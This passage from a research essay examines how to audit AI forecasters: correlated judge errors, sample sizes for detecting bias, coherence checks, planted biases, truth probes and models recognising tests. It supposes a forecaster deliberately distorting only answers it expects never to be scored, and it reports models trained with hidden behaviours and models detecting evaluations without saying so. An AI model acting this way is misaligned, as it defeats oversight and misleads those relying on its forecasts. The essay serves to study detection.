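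Graders can check more when the scenario determines the answer. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) presents models with 2,377 short scenarios with clear causes and asks them to rewrite each one with one event changed. In one, a professor notices that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave him a clear sky, although the clouds would still have come. It answered with what usually accompanies the music, as a conditional forecast would, but the question asked for a counterfactual. Leading models averaged 54%. The test allows several valid answers but excludes scenarios with ambiguous causes, and in policy questions people usually disagree about the causes.

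### When every judge makes the same mistake

Comparing answers cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose a famous study wrongly concludes that mask mandates save lives, and every judge relies on it. The judges would give the same answers if the study were right, so a payment rule that uses only their answers must pay them the same in both cases. A self-resolving market would close at the wrong number. Its guarantee of honesty would also fail, because judges who rely on one study do not have independent evidence.

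Copies of one language model are an extreme case, since they learned the same things from the same data. Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or underlying design, and when they are more accurate. So choosing the most accurate judges can make their errors more alike.

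*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which weakened their majority vote. The vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

Even a modest correlation between judges' errors makes a large panel much less informative. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, the ten are as informative as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28%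 of the paper's comparisons between AI systems, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

A more varied panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect those cases. A panel can also be less varied than it looks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the errors of the two kinds of judge were still correlated.

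Another approach is to give related judges less weight. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes counting a group of models with correlated errors as roughly one vote. This can stop ten related models from outvoting three independent judges that are right, but it can't help when all thirteen are wrong.

Finding mistakes that the judges share requires information from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and identify their shared errors. For void questions, the trusted answers have to come from other questions, such as conditional questions whose conditions occurred or questions answered by randomized trials. This check would miss an error that affects only void questions.

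An organiser could also give the reference panel evidence that the forecasters have not seen, such as an unpublished trial of mask-wearing. The forecasters would then have a reason to predict what the trial found, even if they expected it to contradict the best-known paper. But the panel would still have to judge what a trial of individual mask-wearers implies about a national mandate, and its members could all make the same mistake.

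New evidence can also arrive over time. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's suggestion that, for questions about the distant future, people bet on what a market's price will be in five years, when they will know at least as much as they do now. If one government rejected a policy, traders in the later market might learn from a country that adopted it. If no country does, they may have little evidence beyond the studies already available five years earlier.

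## Which checks would detect a subtle distortion

Suppose an AI forecaster answers thousands of questions about proposed laws, and nearly all its answers are accurate. When asked how likely a recession (Y) is within a year if a certain parliament passes a carbon tax (X), it says 40%, but the right answer is 30%. It gives the tax a 5% chance of passing and puts the chance of a recession at 20% if the tax fails. It also adjusts its related answers to match the 40%, putting the chance of a tax followed by a recession at 2% instead of 1.5%, and the overall chance of a recession at 21% instead of 20.5%. Its written reasoning doesn't reveal the error, since a sensible case for 40% is as easy to write as one for 30%.

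### Four kinds of distortion

The ten extra points could be random noise. A model may output 40% today and 20% tomorrow for the same question, or change its answer because the user mentions an irrelevant detail, such as a cup of coffee. Noise is usually accidental, though someone who wanted to make a forecaster useless could add it deliberately.

A uniform bias pushes every answer the same way, and training can create one by accident. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would turn out well and, separately, for the chance that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for 14 of the models the total was higher, by 4 to 17 points on average. Most models therefore overstate whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but their score is the total minus 100, which is the same whichever answer is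 too high. They also compared models before and after the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, often with feedback from human raters. This stage lowered the total in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. Developers could also create a uniform bias on purpose, for example to make a product sound encouraging.

A model might be biased on one subject, such as carbon taxes, because opponents of the taxes wrote most of the training texts about them, or because raters marked down answers that favoured them. A company or government with an interest in the subject could also train the bias into the model.

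The bias might also affect only forecasts whose conditions will not occur. Training doesn't correct answers to these void questions, so a model that starts out too pessimistic about every unusual policy may stay too pessimistic about those with no real chance of adoption. A forecaster could produce the same pattern deliberately by distorting only the answers it expects nobody to score. It would have to predict which conditions will fail, as it does when it forecasts X, and the better those predictions are, the more precisely it can confine the distortion.

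### How many outcomes would expose it

Suppose there are many questions with the same probabilities as the carbon tax question, and their outcomes are unrelated. If an event has probability p and the forecaster's figure is wrong by g, the error equals two standard errors of the observed frequency after

n = 4p(1 − p) / g²

outcomes.

| Forecast | Right answer | Reported | Resolved questions needed | Questions asked |
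|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 20.5% | 21% | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Tax and recession | 1.5% | 2% | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Recession, given the tax | 30% | 40% | 84 | 1,700 |

After 26,000 questions about recessions in general, the forecaster would have predicted about 5,460 recessions, and 5,330 would have occurred, give or take about 65 by chance. After 84 taxes that passed, it would have predicted 34 recessions, and 25 would have occurred, give or take about four. But only one tax in twenty passes, so getting 84 outcomes requires roughly 1,700 conditional questions.

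The forecast for "tax and recession" works nearly as well per question asked, because it still resolves, as "no", when the tax fails. A forecaster could avoid detection by this test by leaving this forecast at 1.5%, but then it would contradict its own conditional forecast.

These numbers are too low for reliable detection. A true gap of two standard errors reaches the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection and would roughly double every figure here. The numbers are also too low because real outcomes are related, since one global slump would cause recessions in many countries at once.

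*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows by simulation that even perfect forecasts look too low if someone scores them before all the questions are due. This happens because a recession can settle a question early, while "no recession" is certain only at the deadline. Early scoring would therefore hide some of the exaggeration in the carbon tax forecasts.

If the tax had a one in a thousand chance of passing, it would take about 84,000 conditional questions to get 84 outcomes. If the forecaster distorts only its answers about taxes that will certainly fail, resolved questions will never show the bias.

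### What each check would catch

| Check | Random noise | Uniform bias | Bias on one subject | Bias only on conditions that will not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Yes | Only if answers conflict | Only if answers conflict | Only if answers conflict |
| Tests against existing data | Large errors only | Large errors only | Large errors only | No |
| Simulation | Yes | Probably | Only if it covers the subject | Unlikely |
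| Resolved conditionals | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes, if grouped by subject | No |
| Random resolution | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes, if grouped by subject | Yes, if the lottery includes them |
| Peers' answers | Yes | Unless peers share it | Unless peers share it | Unless peers share it |
| Independently trained models | Yes | Often shared | Unless shared | If planted in one model |

Coherence checks easily catch noise, because it makes answers to separate questions conflict. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, yet in 48 of 100 cases its answers allowed an arbitrage profit at least 20 times what rounding could explain. The carbon tax answers allow no profit, because they are consistent with each other. A less careful forecaster that changed only the conditional answer would allow a profit of about 0.002 per ticket. That is also GPT-OSS-120B's average,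 so a single conflict would look like ordinary noise. Recording the direction of each conflict helps, because bias remains after noise averages out over many questions.

Existing data can refute an answer that lies outside the range they allow. With a 5% chance of the tax, and no assumptions about confounding, the chance of a recession if someone imposed it could be anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5%. Both 30% and 40% are well inside that range. Records of similar taxes elsewhere might narrow it, but no such records exist for a policy nobody has tried.

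In a simulation, the researcher can make any condition happen and observe the outcome, so this check detects noise and should detect a bias that affects every answer. It detects a bias against carbon taxes only if the simulated world has carbon taxes and the model treats them like real ones. It may miss a bias that appears only when the condition will never happen, because the researcher is about to make it happen.

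Noise is slow to detect from resolved conditionals because random errors cancel out in the average. If the errors are typically ten points, it takes about 340 resolved questions to show that they worsen the Brier score, even with a noise-free forecast for comparison. An overall average can also easily hide a bias on one subject. If carbon taxes make up 2% of resolved conditionals, a ten-point bias on them moves the average by only 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 210,000 outcomes. If outcomes are grouped by subject, 4,200 are enough, because they would include the 84 on carbon taxes needed to detect the bias. But an auditor who doesn't know which of 50 subjects to suspect needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the 84 to about 230.

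Random resolution detects the distortions that resolved conditionals detect. It also detects bias on options that would otherwise never be chosen, provided the lottery includes them, because the lottery takes place after the forecaster has answered. An agency could choose pilot projects by lottery, but a parliament will not pass a carbon tax that way.

Comparing a forecaster with its peers requires no outcomes and few questions. Suppose honest forecasters typically differ from a panel's median by ten percentage points, in either direction. A consistent ten-point bias would then reach two standard errors after four questions, whether or not their conditions are met, because a stated probability carries more information than a single yes or no. But this shows only that the forecaster differs from the panel, which may itself be wrong or share the bias.

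The same arithmetic applies to models that different developers trained separately. If one developer has planted a bias, its model's answers should differ from the others', even on void questions. Biases that models learn by accident are harder to detect this way, because many models train on the same texts. Fourteen of Cho and Koshiyama's 16 models erred in the same direction, so an unbiased model would have looked like the outlier. No model is corrected on void questions either, so agreement between models is weak evidence that their answers to those questions are right.

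### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can find out what a check misses by planting errors and seeing which ones it detects. Programmers do this with *mutation testing*, in which they put small faults into working code and count how many their tests catch. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) notes that some altered programs behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and that many faults resemble one another, so catching ten may mean little more than catching one. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that the faults a language model writes sometimes belong to the right general class but are not examples of the specific problem the engineers wanted to simulate. A planted bias may likewise differ from the biases that models pick up in training.

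Like coherence checks, metamorphic testing looks at whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, so it needs no answer key. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports 561,267 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that about 60% were real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from zero to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Tests with known answers found more faults overall but missed some that metamorphic tests found. Because the faults were already in the models rather than planted by the researchers, the experiment doesn't show how many both methods missed.

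*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests a bias-detection program on planted biases. The program looks for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasoning. It writes two versions of a loan application that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. For the test, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without disclosing it. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because it misclassified the factor as mentioned.

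The program also found biases that nobody had planted, most of them between 2 and 6 percentage points. Detecting effects this small requires large samples. For example, the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often was based on 2,500 applications. The program tests only the factors that a language model proposes, so it can miss unexpected ones.

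An auditor could use the same method on forecasts by changing which party proposed the carbon tax, provided that the party should make no difference to the economy. A bias against carbon taxes themselves is harder to isolate, because replacing the tax with a different policy also changes the right answer by an unknown amount.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied text-completion prompts. Behaviours were easier to find when models had learned them from documents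 describing them than from examples. These behaviours show up in what a model writes, but an investigator reading conversations would have little chance of noticing that a forecast was 40% when it should have been 30%.

Kaplan's experiment comes closer to measuring a small shift. Kaplan trained two small models on 6,000 medical answers, varied the share that was subtly harmful, and tested whether the models' behaviour on other subjects changed. Before looking for changes, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should differ only by chance. On questions about self-interest, they differed clearly in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the test could detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points on self-interest, depending on the model. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall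 score did not change.

An auditor could do the same with a forecaster by comparing its answers before and after an update. Even without outcomes, this would reveal a new bias on void questions, but not a bias that was there from the start.

Average accuracy can miss a planted bias. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that fabricated news articles moved forecasts in the direction of the fabrication but barely changed average accuracy, because the push was sometimes towards the right answer. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), the Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37 when the fabrications always pushed against the original forecast. An auditor who suspects a bias in a particular direction should therefore test for a shift in that direction as well as for a worse score.

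None of these experiments planted a bias in forecasts that depend on unlikely conditions. A researcher could do so by reusing the test proposed earlier for coherence, with past questions whose unlikely conditions occurred and whose outcomes are kept hidden. She could train one copy of a model to shift its answers by ten points when a condition looks unlikely, leave another copy unchanged, and see which checks distinguish the two. She could then use the hidden outcomes to measure how much the bias reduced accuracy.

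### Looking for the right answer inside the model

If a model computes 30% and then reports 40%, its internal activity might still contain the 30%. But if it learned the bias from its training data, 40% is what it predicts, and there may be no better number to find.

Early work tried to find what a model treats as true without using any known answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave a model each question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ that made this sum as small as possible:

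(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Suppose a probe ignores truth and responds only to whether a question mentions a tax. If the question does, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0. Otherwise, it does the reverse. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

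Farquhar and colleagues observed this in practice. They took film reviews that a probe could sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Coherence checks can also detect something other than what they are meant to measure.

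Later methods have not solved this. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. It did no better than guessing when the goal was to prefer poems that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference the model had no reason to apply. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements. Almost all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead of factual correctness. That is worrying for policy forecasts, where political leaning may be the source of the bias. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed without known answers.

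Probes trained on statements with known answers do better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that they mostly transfer to new kinds of statement better than the wording alone would allow. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on simple statements, yet reversed true and false in the model's early layers when statements contained "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes that worked across five types of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that a simple probe can fail when another could still recover the truth.

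These probes mostly sort statements into true and false. To detect the distortion in the carbon tax forecast, a probe would have to distinguish 30% from 40% on a question with no known answer to train on.

Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training looks more promising. Kaplan's Qwen model normally reasons in writing before it answers. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, its answers looked no different from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers about self-interest 30 points less often. Its internal activity had moved 71% of the way towards that of a model trained only on harmful advice, so the internal measure detected a change that the ordinary test did not. But training on correct advice alone also shifted this measure, by about twice as much as the harmful content then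 added. An internal change should therefore be compared with the effect of harmless training before it is treated as evidence of bias.

### Recognising a test

A simulation shows how a model makes real forecasts only if the model answers the same way in both settings. Language models can often tell the difference. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so a model's written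 output is becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it has noticed a test.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that simple probes of a Llama model's internals could separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for all six models it examined.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. Kaplan's questions looked very test-like, but answers to the most test-like questions about self-interest shifted no less than answers to the others. Some apparent recognition may also be sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

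Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks are recognizable as tests because they involve high-stakes situations in which nobody is likely to be using the model yet. With policy forecasts, a test could miss a distortion even if the model did not recognize the test, because a bias against carbon taxes in real countries might not extend to a civilization in Freeciv. Random resolution avoids this problem because the test questions are the real ones.
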